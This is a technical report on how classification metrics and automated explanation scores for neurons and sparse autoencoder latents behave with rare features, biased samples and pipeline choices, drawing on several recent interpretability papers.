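The paper treats the label as the predictor, so its "recall" is precision in this report, and its "precision" is recall. Likewise, its "inverse AUC" is what most people would call the unit's AUC, or AUROC, and its "inverse AUPRC" is the unit's area under the precision-recall curve. The table gives the paper's results in this report's terms.

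| Score | Missing labels: real, simulated | Extra labels: real, simulated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99%, 100% | 100%, 100% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99%, 100% | 99%, 100% | Pass |
| F1 | 94%, 100% | 100%, 100% | Pass |
| IoU | 94%, 100% | 100%, 100% | Pass |
| AUPRC, label as predictor | 96%, 100% | 99%, 100% | Pass |
| AUPRC, unit as predictor | 99%, 100% | 96%, 89.5% | Borderline |
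| Precision | 99%, 100% | 0%, 0% | Fail |
| Recall | 46%, 0% | 100%, 100% | Fail |
| AUROC, unit as predictor | 53%, 60% | 100%, 100% | Fail |
| AUROC, label as predictor | 95%, 100% | 59%, 60% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy, unit as predictor | 64%, 60% | 100%, 100% | Fail |
| Difference in average activation | 60%, 60% | 99%, 100% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 24%, 60% | 70%, 70% | Fail |

Intersection over union (IoU) is $TP/(TP+FP+FN)$, and it always ranks units in the same order as F1. Cosine similarity is correlation computed without subtracting each list's average. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of negatives on which the unit is inactive. Gurnee and colleagues used the difference in average activation in their simplest search for neurons.

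Of the remaining five scores, balanced accuracy with the label as predictor fails, and so does a correlation between ranks. The results for an information-based score are inconclusive. The other two scores are correlations calculated on a special sample, described below.

Precision completely fails the test that adds labels, because a unit that fires only on inputs with the feature keeps a precision of 1 when other inputs are labeled too. Recall completely fails the test that deletes labels, because random deletion leaves it unchanged on average. F1 passes both tests because it combines the two scores in a harmonic mean. Oikarinen and colleagues tried other harmonic means and found that combining a score that fails one test with a score that fails the other usually produces a metric that passes both.

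The researchers say that nobody should rely on a failing metric by itself, but a metric that passes can still have other faults. For example, when they added 1 to every activation of some units in a bird classifier, cosine similarity became almost useless for matching those units to their known features, while correlation didn't change.

### Why the failures grow with rarity

Take a simulated unit that fires on exactly the inputs with a feature, and let $p$ be the feature's base rate. After the Missing Labels Test, half of the unit's firings have no label. As shares of all inputs, true positives and false positives are both $p/2$, and there are no false negatives:

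$$F_1 = \frac{2(p/2)}{2(p/2) + p/2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

F1 falls by a third however rare the feature is, because the base rate cancels. It falls by the same amount in the Extra Labels Test, which produces $p$ true positives and $p$ false negatives.

AUROC and balanced accuracy depend on the false-positive rate, which is the number of false positives divided by the number of negatives. Here that rate is $p/(2-p)$, and each score falls by half that amount. Accuracy falls by $p/2$.

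| Base rate | Fall in F1 | Fall in AUROC | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.026 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.33 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.33 | 0.00025 | 0.0005 |

This explains why many results in the first table are 60%. The researchers simulated five base rates, and these scores fell by more than 0.001 at the three highest.

The real units show the same dependence. In a bird photograph dataset where every feature appears in at least 5% of images, removing half the labels lowered AUROC for all the units tested. It lowered AUROC for only 21% of the output units of an ImageNet classifier, where a typical class makes up 0.1% of images. The random labels don't seem to be responsible, because the same scores passed and failed as in the list above when real subclasses and superclasses of ImageNet categories were used instead.

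The cut-off of 0.001 is arbitrary, and it affects how often AUROC passes. In one version of the ImageNet test, AUROC fell by more than 0.001 for 21% of units, but by more than 0.0001 for 78%. The score usually moves in the right direction, but by too little to be useful if there is any noise in the labels or the sample. With a lower cut-off, AUROC would still fail once features were rare enough, because the fall in AUROC approaches zero as features get rarer. F1 would pass at every base rate with any cut-off below one third.

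AUROC can be useful when some positives are unlabelled. Some researchers generate positives with a language or image model and treat all of a natural dataset as negatives, although some of those inputs contain the feature. If the feature is rare, these unlabelled positives have little effect on AUROC. But a label that really is too narrow also has little effect on it, so Oikarinen and colleagues recommend combining AUROC with another score.

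### How sampling can undo a pass

F1 passes both tests, yet the paper-title neuron scored above 0.95 on it. The tests used inputs at their natural frequencies, whereas the title dataset had sampled negatives. Oikarinen and colleagues found a similar effect with correlation on a "top-and-random" sample, which several automated scoring methods use. For each unit, they drew 25 inputs from the 0.2% with the highest activations and 25 at random from the whole dataset.

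In the Extra Labels Test, correlation fell for nearly 100% of real units on uniform samples but for only 60% on top-and-random samples. The simulated units show that this difference arises because extra labels are on inputs where the unit is inactive, so they can lower the score only if the sample includes at least one extra-labeled input. The middle column below gives the chance that 25 random inputs include one, which closely matches the researchers' results.

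| Base rate | Chance that 25 random inputs include an extra label | Cases in which correlation fell |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 22.2% | 22.6% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.25% | 0.1% |

Sampling can also keep F1 high when labels are wrong. Suppose a unit fires on 1,000 inputs in a corpus of a million, a rate of 0.1%, and these are exactly the inputs with the feature. If another 1,000 inputs are randomly labeled as having the feature, they become false negatives and F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. But a sample of 25 of the unit's firings and 25 random inputs contains on average only 0.025 of the extra labels, so F1 stays at 1 about 97.5% of the time. If the sample contains one extra label, F1 falls only to 0.98.

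The paper-title neuron has the opposite problem, since it fires on many inputs that lack the label. The Missing Labels Test imitates this by deleting labels. If half of the 1,000 labels are deleted, a probing dataset with all 500 remaining positives and 1,500 random negatives will contain on average only 0.75 of the 500 unlabelled firings, so the F1 score will be about 0.999.

| Change to the labels | F1, whole corpus | F1, all positives and three times as many random negatives | F1, 25 firings and 25 random inputs |
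|---|---|---|---|
| Half deleted | 0.67 | 0.999 | 0.67 |
| Doubled | 0.67 | 0.67 | Usually 1.00 |

Choosing inputs by label therefore hides firings that the feature doesn't explain, while choosing them by activation hides inputs that have the feature but don't make the unit fire. A top-and-random sample would probably have shown that the title neuron also fires on section titles, provided it fires about as strongly on them as on paper titles.

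Oikarinen and colleagues note that correcting for the sampling would let such samples pass the Extra Labels Test. That is true on average, but each of the 25 random inputs would represent about 40,000 inputs. The estimated F1 for a single unit would therefore be 1 in most samples, but about 0.05 in a sample with one extra label.

The researchers also checked whether each score could match units of known function to the right features. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate feature and measured how consistently the correct pairings ranked highest, from about 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88 over ten setups. On top-and-random samples it dropped to 0.66, below plain accuracy at 0.72. F1 scored 0.81, perhaps because turning activations into firings discards their strength. Nearly all the units tested were output units, and the researchers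 caution that units in the middle of a network may behave differently.

### AUROC, AUPRC and the Matthews coefficient

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, AUROC, is the AUC from the earlier examples, with ties counting as one half. Recall is computed only from positives and the false-positive rate only from negatives, so the base rate does not affect the area.

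The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. Researchers usually estimate the area under this curve (AUPRC) with average precision, which sums the precision at each threshold, weighted by the gain in recall since the previous one. A unit that ranks inputs at random has an AUPRC equal to the base rate, and the score of any imperfect unit falls as positives become rarer. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with two groups of patients. The classifier's scores for positives have the same distribution in both groups, as do its scores for negatives, but average precision is 0.918 in the group with 50% positives and 0.463 in the group with 5%.

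The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells of the table at a single threshold:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the Pearson correlation between the labels and the predictions when both are lists of zeros and ones, as *Plus ça change* explains. It runs from −1 to 1, and a unit that never fires gets 0, however high its accuracy. Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, propose it as the standard score for two-class problems. *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, calls it robust to class imbalance and adds that, unlike F1, it stays the same if the positive and negative classes are swapped.

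"Robust" can easily mislead here. A large negative class can't inflate the MCC in the way it inflates accuracy, but the value still depends on the base rate. When true negatives vastly outnumber everything else, the formula simplifies to:

$$\text{MCC} \approx \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$$

For a rare feature, the MCC is therefore close to F1 and falls with precision in much the same way.

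The next table shows all three scores for the constructed paper-title neuron on the same four sets of negatives, assuming that its activation has the same value whenever it fires and is zero otherwise.

| Negatives | Base rate | AUROC | AUPRC | MCC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 999,000 in the corpus | 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| All except section titles | 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
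| 3,000 at random | 25% | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,100 section titles and 1,900 others at random | 25% | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

AUROC is the only score that doesn't change between the corpus and the random sample, at 0.98 in both. This stability across base rates doesn't make it a good measure of coverage, because it is 0.98 even though paper titles explain fewer than half of the neuron's firings in the corpus.

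AUROC depends on the mix of negatives because it is the average of the AUROCs against each group of negatives, weighted by the group's share. The neuron's AUROC is 0.48 against section titles alone, slightly worse than chance, and 0.98 against other text. Section titles are 0.1% of the corpus's negatives, so they barely affect the average. Reporting a separate AUROC for each group would reveal the neuron's failure on section titles, and these figures would not depend on how many examples of each group the researcher collected. AUPRC isn't a weighted average of per-group values, because precision pools the false positives from every group.

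### The dispute over AUPRC

Many researchers prefer AUPRC to AUROC for imbalanced data. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) make the best-known case for precision-recall plots in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They argue that ROC plots can mislead because people misread specificity, the share of negatives that a classifier correctly labels negative. The title neuron's specificity of 99.88% looks excellent, but its precision, which a precision-recall plot shows directly, is 44%.

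McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, accept that the curves can be informative but reject imbalance as a general reason to compare models by AUPRC. Let $t$ be the score of a randomly chosen positive, $\text{FPR}(t)$ the share of negatives that score above it, and $F(t)$ the share of all inputs that do. Their first theorem is:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - E[\text{FPR}(t)] \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-p)\,E\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{F(t)}\right]$$

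Within a fixed dataset, the only difference that depends on the model is the division by $F(t)$. Few inputs score above a high threshold, so $F(t)$ is small there and false positives near the top of the ranking count for more.

Correcting an error near the top of a ranking raises average precision much more than correcting one further down. Suppose 100 inputs include two positives, ranked 2nd and 50th, which gives an average precision of 0.27. Moving the first positive up one place raises average precision by 0.25, while moving the second up one place raises it by only 0.0004. Either move raises AUROC by 0.005.

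According to McDermott and colleagues, the choice of metric should therefore depend on which mistakes matter. They recommend AUPRC when someone will act only on the highest-scoring items and false alarms are expensive, as in choosing a few molecules for laboratory tests. They recommend AUROC when missed positives are worse than false alarms, or when nobody knows yet how people will use the model.

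They also prove that, under certain conditions, AUPRC favours improvements in a subgroup with a higher base rate over those in a subgroup with a lower one. In their simulations with base rates of 5% and 1%, selecting models by AUPRC mainly helped the 5% group, and one procedure lowered the 1% group's AUROC. On real data, results were mixed when the groups had similar base rates, and the effect grew as the rates moved apart. If a feature is common in code and rare in prose, choosing units by AUPRC could similarly favour those that work well in code.

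A survey of more than 1.5 million papers found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better than AUROC under class imbalance. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, respond more directly to Saito and Rehmsmeier. They simulated three classifiers on datasets of 10,000 inputs with 1%, 10% or 50% positives. Each classifier's median AUROC stayed constant, while its AUPRC changed drastically. Subtracting the random baseline from AUPRC, or dividing by it, didn't remove the effect, because the size of the change depends on the classifier. So AUPRCs from datasets with different base rates aren't comparable even after either adjustment.

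Richardson and colleagues concede that AUROC can fail to distinguish a classifier that does well at the top of the ranking from one that does well lower down. They propose a partial AUROC, which covers only false-positive rates up to a limit such as 10%. A limit of 10% is far too loose for most features of text. If a feature has a base rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 10% means about 100 false positives for every positive in the corpus. A limit near 0.1% would make more sense, but measuring such low rates takes many thousands of negatives.

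*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), a broader review of medical prediction, finds "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". It criticises AUPRC for mixing the quality of a ranking with a judgement about which errors matter, since precision and recall leave out true negatives. Of the 32 measures it reviews, only F1 fails both main criteria, which are that correct probabilities get the best expected score and that the measure handles the consequences of errors properly. These objections matter less for units, whose activations aren't probabilities and aren't used to decide treatment. Van Calster and colleagues also accept that true negatives may be largely irrelevant outside medicine, and for a feature found in one token in a thousand, nearly every token is a true negative.

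More recent papers still differ on whether to prefer AUPRC to AUROC. *VAE-Inf* (2026) repeats the usual argument for AUPRC and cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for it. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) cites McDermott and colleagues for the view that neither is always preferable. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) seems to take the soundest approach of the three, because it selects models by average precision (an estimate of AUPRC) for its emphasis on the top of the ranking, where a screening tool operates. It also reports AUROC and warns against comparing average precision across datasets with different base rates.

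Neither AUROC nor AUPRC is the best choice for matching units to features. In Oikarinen and colleagues' test on units of known function, with the unit as predictor, AUROC scored an average of 0.76 and AUPRC 0.69, both below F1 and well below correlation. AUPRC was almost perfect on ImageNet's 1,000 classes but fell to 0.11 when the researchers added 400 broader categories and units for them, while correlation still scored 0.94. This is probably because a unit for beagles is also more active on other dogs than on anything else, so its AUPRC for "dog" is nearly as high as its AUPRC for "beagle".

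## What do automated explanation scores miss?

A sparse autoencoder can have hundreds of thousands of latents, too many for people to describe by hand. Researchers therefore use one language model, the explainer, to write a short description of each latent, and a second, the judge, to test it. The judge is given the description and a set of texts, only some of which make the latent fire, and predicts which ones do. The explanation score measures how well these predictions match the texts on which the latent actually fires.

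In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open-source version of this pipeline. They ran language models over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each latent fired. The explainer read 40 extracts of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens marked and their activations listed.

Researchers have adopted two scores for explanations of latents, **detection** and **fuzzing**. In detection, the judge reads whole texts and uses the description to predict whether the latent fires anywhere in each one. In fuzzing, some tokens in every text are marked, and the judge decides whether they fit the description. The marks are on firing tokens if the latent fires in that text, and on other tokens if it doesn't. Suppose a latent fires on "the" only in legal documents, and the explainer describes it as "the word 'the'".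 That description would score well on fuzzing, because the marked tokens in texts where the latent doesn't fire are mostly other words. It would score badly on detection, because nearly all of those texts contain "the".

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing sparse autoencoders, uses a smaller version of detection. For each latent, the judge reads 14 sequences in shuffled order. Two have the latent's highest activations, two are sampled in a way that favours high activations, and ten are random. The score is the judge's accuracy. If the latent does not fire on any of the ten random sequences, a judge that always answered "no" would score 0.71, and a description that fitted only half of the four sequences on which the latent fires would score 0.86.

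### The mirror image of the title neuron

Suppose a latent fires on all 1,000 paper-title tokens in the constructed corpus and on nothing else, and the explainer describes it as "headings". The description is too broad, since it also fits the 1,100 section-title tokens. If we treat the latent as a predictor of headings, its precision is 1.00, its recall is 0.48 and its F1 is 0.65.

To score the description, a researcher samples some tokens where the latent fires and ten random tokens where it doesn't. About one in 900 of the tokens where it doesn't fire is a section title, so the ten include a section title only about 1% of the time. In the other 99% of tests, a competent judge makes no mistakes and the description looks perfect.

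| | Paper-title neuron | "Headings" latent |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Label too narrow | Description too broad |
| How the researcher chooses positives | By label | By firing |
| Inputs that are too rare in the sample | Firings without the feature | Feature inputs without a firing |
| Inflated score | Precision | Recall |

The arithmetic is the same for real tests, which draw whole texts instead of single tokens. If a description wrongly covers a share $e$ of silent texts, the chance that $n$ random silent texts include at least one wrongly covered text is $1-(1-e)^n$. Paulo and colleagues say that each latent fires on less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts. The last column below assumes that the latent fires on one text in 10,000 and that the description fits every such text.

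| Silent texts wrongly covered | Revealed by 5 | Revealed by 10 | Revealed by 100 | Share of fitting texts on which the latent fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 10% | 63% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 1% | 50% |

In the middle row, the latent fails to activate on ten out of every eleven texts that fit the description. A SAEBench-style test would reveal this about 1% of the time, and even then the score would drop only from 1.00 to 0.93.

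As with top-and-random samples, weighting helps little here. The true recall is 0.09, but in a test with 100 firing and 100 silent texts, the weighted estimate would be 1.00 if no silent text fitted the description and 0.01 if one did.

The half of the test that uses firing texts works much better. If those texts are a random sample of the firings, the share that fits the description estimates the description's coverage, as in a raw-count audit, with a language model doing the labelling. Paulo and colleagues draw ten firing texts from each tenth of the activation distribution, which is close to a random sample. A description that fits only half of the firings would therefore fail on about 50 of the 100 texts.

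### Highly scored explanations that failed another test

Huang and colleagues made the same argument in 2023 about OpenAI's test of GPT-4's explanations of neurons. That test used simulation, in which the judge predicts an activation for every token and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Each neuron's test set had five texts with top activations and five random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation often misses extra labels on this kind of sample.

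In their example, a neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". A researcher would notice the mistake only if one of the five random texts contained "2001". If a small share $s$ of texts contains "2001", the chance of that is about $5s$.

OpenAI had published explanations for about 300,000 neurons, and about 1,700 of the explanations scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of these high-scoring explanations. To test whether an explanation was too broad, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fitted it, put them into sentences and checked whether the neuron fired. To test whether the neuron also fired on tokens the explanation didn't cover, they searched a large corpus for tokens on which it fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fitted the explanation. They also checked the resulting sentences by hand.

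The 300 explanations had an average F1 of 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons. One neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so it didn't help identify the better explanations. However, all 300 had original scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation.

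The low F1 may be partly due to the threshold. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a firing, which is a poor cut-off for many neurons, whereas a correlation gives weak activations much less weight. OpenAI had also claimed only that a score above 0.8 meant the explanation accounted for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. But the threshold can't explain why the neurons did not fire on about a third of the inputs that fitted their explanations, since a higher threshold would only have increased that fraction.

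### Silent texts on which a similar latent fires

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) tested the same latent descriptions against random negatives and harder ones. They trained autoencoders on eight language models and took 100 random active latents from each. One model wrote a description of each latent, and another used it to tell up to 50 texts on which the latent fired from 50 random texts on which it didn't. The judge then repeated the test with harder negatives, which were up to 50 texts on which the latent didn't fire but another latent with a similar learned direction did. Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B alternated as explainer and judge.

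The table shows the average AUROC for the random latents in ordinary autoencoders.

| Model | Qwen explains: random | Qwen explains: harder | Mistral explains: random | Mistral explains: harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
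| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |

The harder texts lowered the score in all 16 comparisons, by between 0.04 and 0.16. When Qwen wrote the explanations, the average fell from 0.79 to 0.68, losing about 40% of its margin over guessing. Scores also moved closer together. Gemma-2-9B scored 0.08 higher than GPT-2 on random texts where the feature was inactive, but the same as GPT-2 on the harder texts.

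The choice of silent texts can also change which autoencoder looks better. The paper mainly proposes training autoencoders after removing a single direction that dominates the activations. On Qwen-2.5-7B, when Mistral wrote the explanations, this raised the AUROC of the 100 most important latents from 0.586 to 0.699 with random silent texts, but on the harder texts the AUROC went from 0.625 to 0.621. When Qwen wrote the explanations, the gain was 0.20 on random texts and 0.12 on the harder ones. The new method may well produce latents that are easier to describe, but most of the evidence for that comes from the test with random silent texts.

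The harder texts test whether a description distinguishes a latent from its neighbours. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, argues that many descriptions don't. A public collection of 722 latents, hand-annotated by researchers, had only 235 different annotations, and 101 latents shared the annotation "plural nouns". These figures probably overstate the problem for a typical dictionary. The collection covers two language models and many layers, and latents in different models or layers may share a description harmlessly. Its most common annotations are also nearly all about nouns, pronouns and verbs.

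McCann proposes a score for how well an explanation distinguishes a latent from similar ones. Each latent is compared with the neighbours whose firings overlap with it most, using pairs of texts in which one text activates the latent but not the neighbour, and the other activates the neighbour but not the latent. The score is how often a judge rates the first text as the better fit to the explanation. The explanation "plural nouns" would score about 0.5 against another plural-noun latent, however well it predicted firings against random text. McCann hasn't yet tested the score with a judge.

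### A rule that never reads the explanation

Firing and silent texts can also differ in ways unrelated to the latent. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random latents from GPT-2 small. Each latent has 20 firing examples and 5 silent ones. The firing examples are 17-token extracts centred on the strongest activation, so the ninth token is the peak in 91.3% of them and is almost always marked. In the silent examples, the code uses a fixed random seed to pick the marked positions, which almost never include the ninth token.

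Chen tested a rule that outputs "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had judged these examples. Another rule, which uses only the number of marks, scored 0.969. It works because silent examples have more marks than the others (3.6 on average, against 1.9).

The stored runs don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version of the code was used. If the marks in silent examples were instead at random positions, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the judges. The mark-counting rule is safer evidence because it doesn't depend on those positions.

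A general formula gives the limit for any such rule. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the distributions of marks in firing and silent examples. The total variation distance, $\text{TV}$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event, such as "the ninth token is marked". A rule that uses only the marks has a balanced accuracy of at most:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\text{TV}(P_+,P_-)\right)$$

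Such a rule can't score above 0.5 if the distributions are identical, but it can reach 1.0 if they never overlap, even without any information about the text or the latent.

Other pipelines have similar problems. In newer Neuronpedia runs for 12 latents from Gemma-2-2B, the peak can be anywhere in the extract, and the equivalent of the ninth-token rule scores only 0.552. The mark-counting rule still scores 0.981, while the judges score 0.794. The current version of Paulo and colleagues' code marks the same position in every silent example, so answering "no" whenever that position is marked scores 0.978. SAEBench shows its texts without marks, so none of these rules applies to it.

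This doesn't show that the language-model judges exploited the marks. The ninth-token rule and the right answer differed on only 16 examples per judge, and on those the judges mostly gave the right answer. The judges did tend to be more accurate on latents where the mark-counting rule did well. That could be because they noticed the number of marks or because some latents are easier, and Chen doesn't determine which. A judge trained on such examples is more likely to learn the shortcut. A small model that Chen trained to predict firings from the stored extracts scored 0.526 with explanations, and the same design trained without explanations scored 0.438.

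If the simple rule scores high, the real score needs other support, as in Kale and Vishwanath's check on prompt-injection data. Testing the same latent with another latent's explanation can provide some. On natural text cut at random points, a commercial model called Jev predicted activations with a correlation of 0.331 using the right explanation and 0.013 using another latent's, so explanations can carry real information.

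### How much the pipeline moves the score

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how far scores depend on choices that have little to do with the latent. They worked with about 250 latents per experiment from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the corpus, the random draw of firing examples, the explainer and the wording of the description, one at a time, and kept the same judge throughout.

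Their measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between latents:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

A value near 1 means that each latent keeps its score when the pipeline changes. Estimates can fall slightly below zero if the scores show no consistency. Each cell below gives Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

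| What varies | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.03, 0.16 |
| Random draw | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.02, −0.05 |
| Explainer | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.57, 0.44 |
| Wording | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.86, 0.93 |

Detection and simulation scores hardly change when someone rewords the description, but they change a great deal with a new sample of examples. The ten latents with the highest detection scores in one sample overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as two random sets of ten would. Fuzzing scores were unreliable even when only the wording changed.

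Some of the variation between corpora may be real, since a latent for Python code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But scores also differed between two general collections of web text, which is harder to explain that way.

The paper concludes that these choices account for more of the variance than the design of the autoencoder does, and warns against comparing designs by their scores. The warning applies most strongly to individual latents, because noise from random draws largely cancels when a researcher averages over 250 latents. The average detection score for Pythia-160M varied only from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four corpora. But a change of corpus can also shift every latent's score in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove that shift. The average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705.

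### The case for cheap balanced tests

Balanced tests, like balanced probing datasets, exist because a random sample of affordable size would contain hardly any firings of a rare latent. Detection and fuzzing are also much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents on 100 texts each with Llama 70B would cost $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. Simulation would cost $3,600 in its cheapest form and $18,700 if the judge predicted one token at a time.

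They also compared the scores with human ratings of 81 explanations on 700 texts. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so the two methods that need less compute did about as well as simulation or better. But the raters chose from four options, ranging from "not related to the text" to a full description of the activations, and none of these covered whether the explanation also fits texts on which the latent does not activate. Agreement with the ratings is therefore good evidence that a score can identify explanations that fit the activations, but weak evidence that it can identify ones that are too broad.

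People also use the scores to rank explanations and discard bad ones. Random silent texts are enough to reveal very broad descriptions, such as one that fits one text in ten, and the firing texts reveal descriptions of something unrelated. The scores are less reliable for choosing between two good candidates. Suppose a latent fires on one text in 10,000. Description A misses 3% of the firings and fits nothing else, while description B fits every firing and also one silent text in 1,000.

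| Description | Expected balanced accuracy | F1 in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.985 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.9995 | 0.17 |

A researcher who picked the higher balanced score would choose B. McCann therefore expects explainers selected by such scores to drift towards generic descriptions. No experiment here shows that drift directly, but one result from Paulo and colleagues is consistent with it. They found that explanations written from firings of all strengths could be too broad, yet these scored higher on average than explanations written only from top activations. Part of the higher score is surely deserved, since these explanations also cover more of the weaker firings.

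The evidence on rankings of latents is mixed. Chen compared Jev's simulation scores for 49 latents on Neuronpedia's centred extracts and on natural text. The average fell from 0.478 on the extracts to 0.331 on natural text, but the two rankings correlated at 0.73, and a preregistered test did not show that the centring had reordered the latents. van der Ben and colleagues found almost no agreement between top-ten lists from different draws. A ranking can be roughly right and still be useless for choosing the top ten, especially when many latents have similar scores.

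### Which changes would repair which faults

Adding more random texts on which the latent is silent is an inefficient way to detect that a description is too broad. It is better to choose texts that fit the description, as Huang and colleagues did, and check whether the latent fires on them. If it fires on only 9% of the texts that fit, a random sample of 100 such texts will include about 91 on which it is silent. But in that example, a judge would have to read about 91,000 random texts to find 100 that fit, so the researcher needs to search for matching texts or generate them.

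A researcher can collect texts where a neighbouring latent fires but the latent under test is silent in one pass over the corpus, because that pass records every latent's firings. The researcher can also count these texts and treat them as a stratum. Suppose they make up one in 1,000 texts in the corpus, and the description of the latent under test fits 40 of 50 sampled from them. The description then wrongly covers at least about 0.08% of the corpus. Fifty silent texts drawn at random would have only about a 4% chance of including any of these wrongly covered texts.

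| Fault | Change to the test set | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Description fits rare silent texts | Choose texts that fit the description, then check for firings | Yes, Huang and colleagues |
| Description also fits a neighbouring latent | Add silent texts on which the neighbour fires | Yes, Delisle and Tan |
| Description fits only the strongest firings | Sample firings of all strengths | Yes, Paulo and colleagues |
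| Position of the peak gives away the answer | Cut texts at random points | Yes, Chen |
| Marks give away the answer | Copy the marks for silent texts from random firing texts | No, though Chen proves that it works in theory |
| Individual scores change with the draw | Use more firing examples and repeat the draw | van der Ben and colleagues repeated draws to measure the problem |

Each change leaves the other faults in place. Cutting texts at random points doesn't address a description that is too broad, and adding harder silent texts doesn't help if their marks still reveal that they are silent. The test must also exclude the examples shown to the explainer. Chen found that Paulo and colleagues' code uses the same random seed for both sets, so the explainer had already read 10 of each latent's 50 test examples.

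Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that a low score doesn't show whether the explainer or the autoencoder caused it. If feature absorption stops a latent for words starting with S from firing on some of those words, "starts with S" may still be its best short description. A better test set would lower that description's score, and rewriting the description would not raise it much.

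## What happens to rare features when scores are averaged?

Papers that compare sparse autoencoders usually report one average score for a whole dictionary, the set of latents an autoencoder learns. Rare features can disappear from that average in three ways. The average may weight each latent in proportion to how often it fires. It may weight all latents equally but include few rare ones. Or a filter may remove rare latents before scoring.

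Suppose a dictionary has 900 common latents that each score 0.9 and 100 rare ones that each score 0.3. The plain mean is 0.84. If the rare latents produce only 0.1% of all firings, the mean weighted by firings is 0.999 × 0.9 + 0.001 × 0.3, or about 0.899. If a filter removes the rare latents, the mean is 0.90. The table shows how little these averages depend on the rare latents' score.

| Score of the rare latents | Plain mean | Mean weighted by firings | Mean without rare latents |
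|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9000 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.8994 | 0.90 |
| 0.0 | 0.81 | 0.8991 | 0.90 |

If a new training method made the rare latents useless but raised the common ones from 0.900 to 0.901, the weighted mean would go up. The plain mean would fall, but a reader who saw only 0.84 couldn't tell the original dictionary from one in which every latent scored 0.84.

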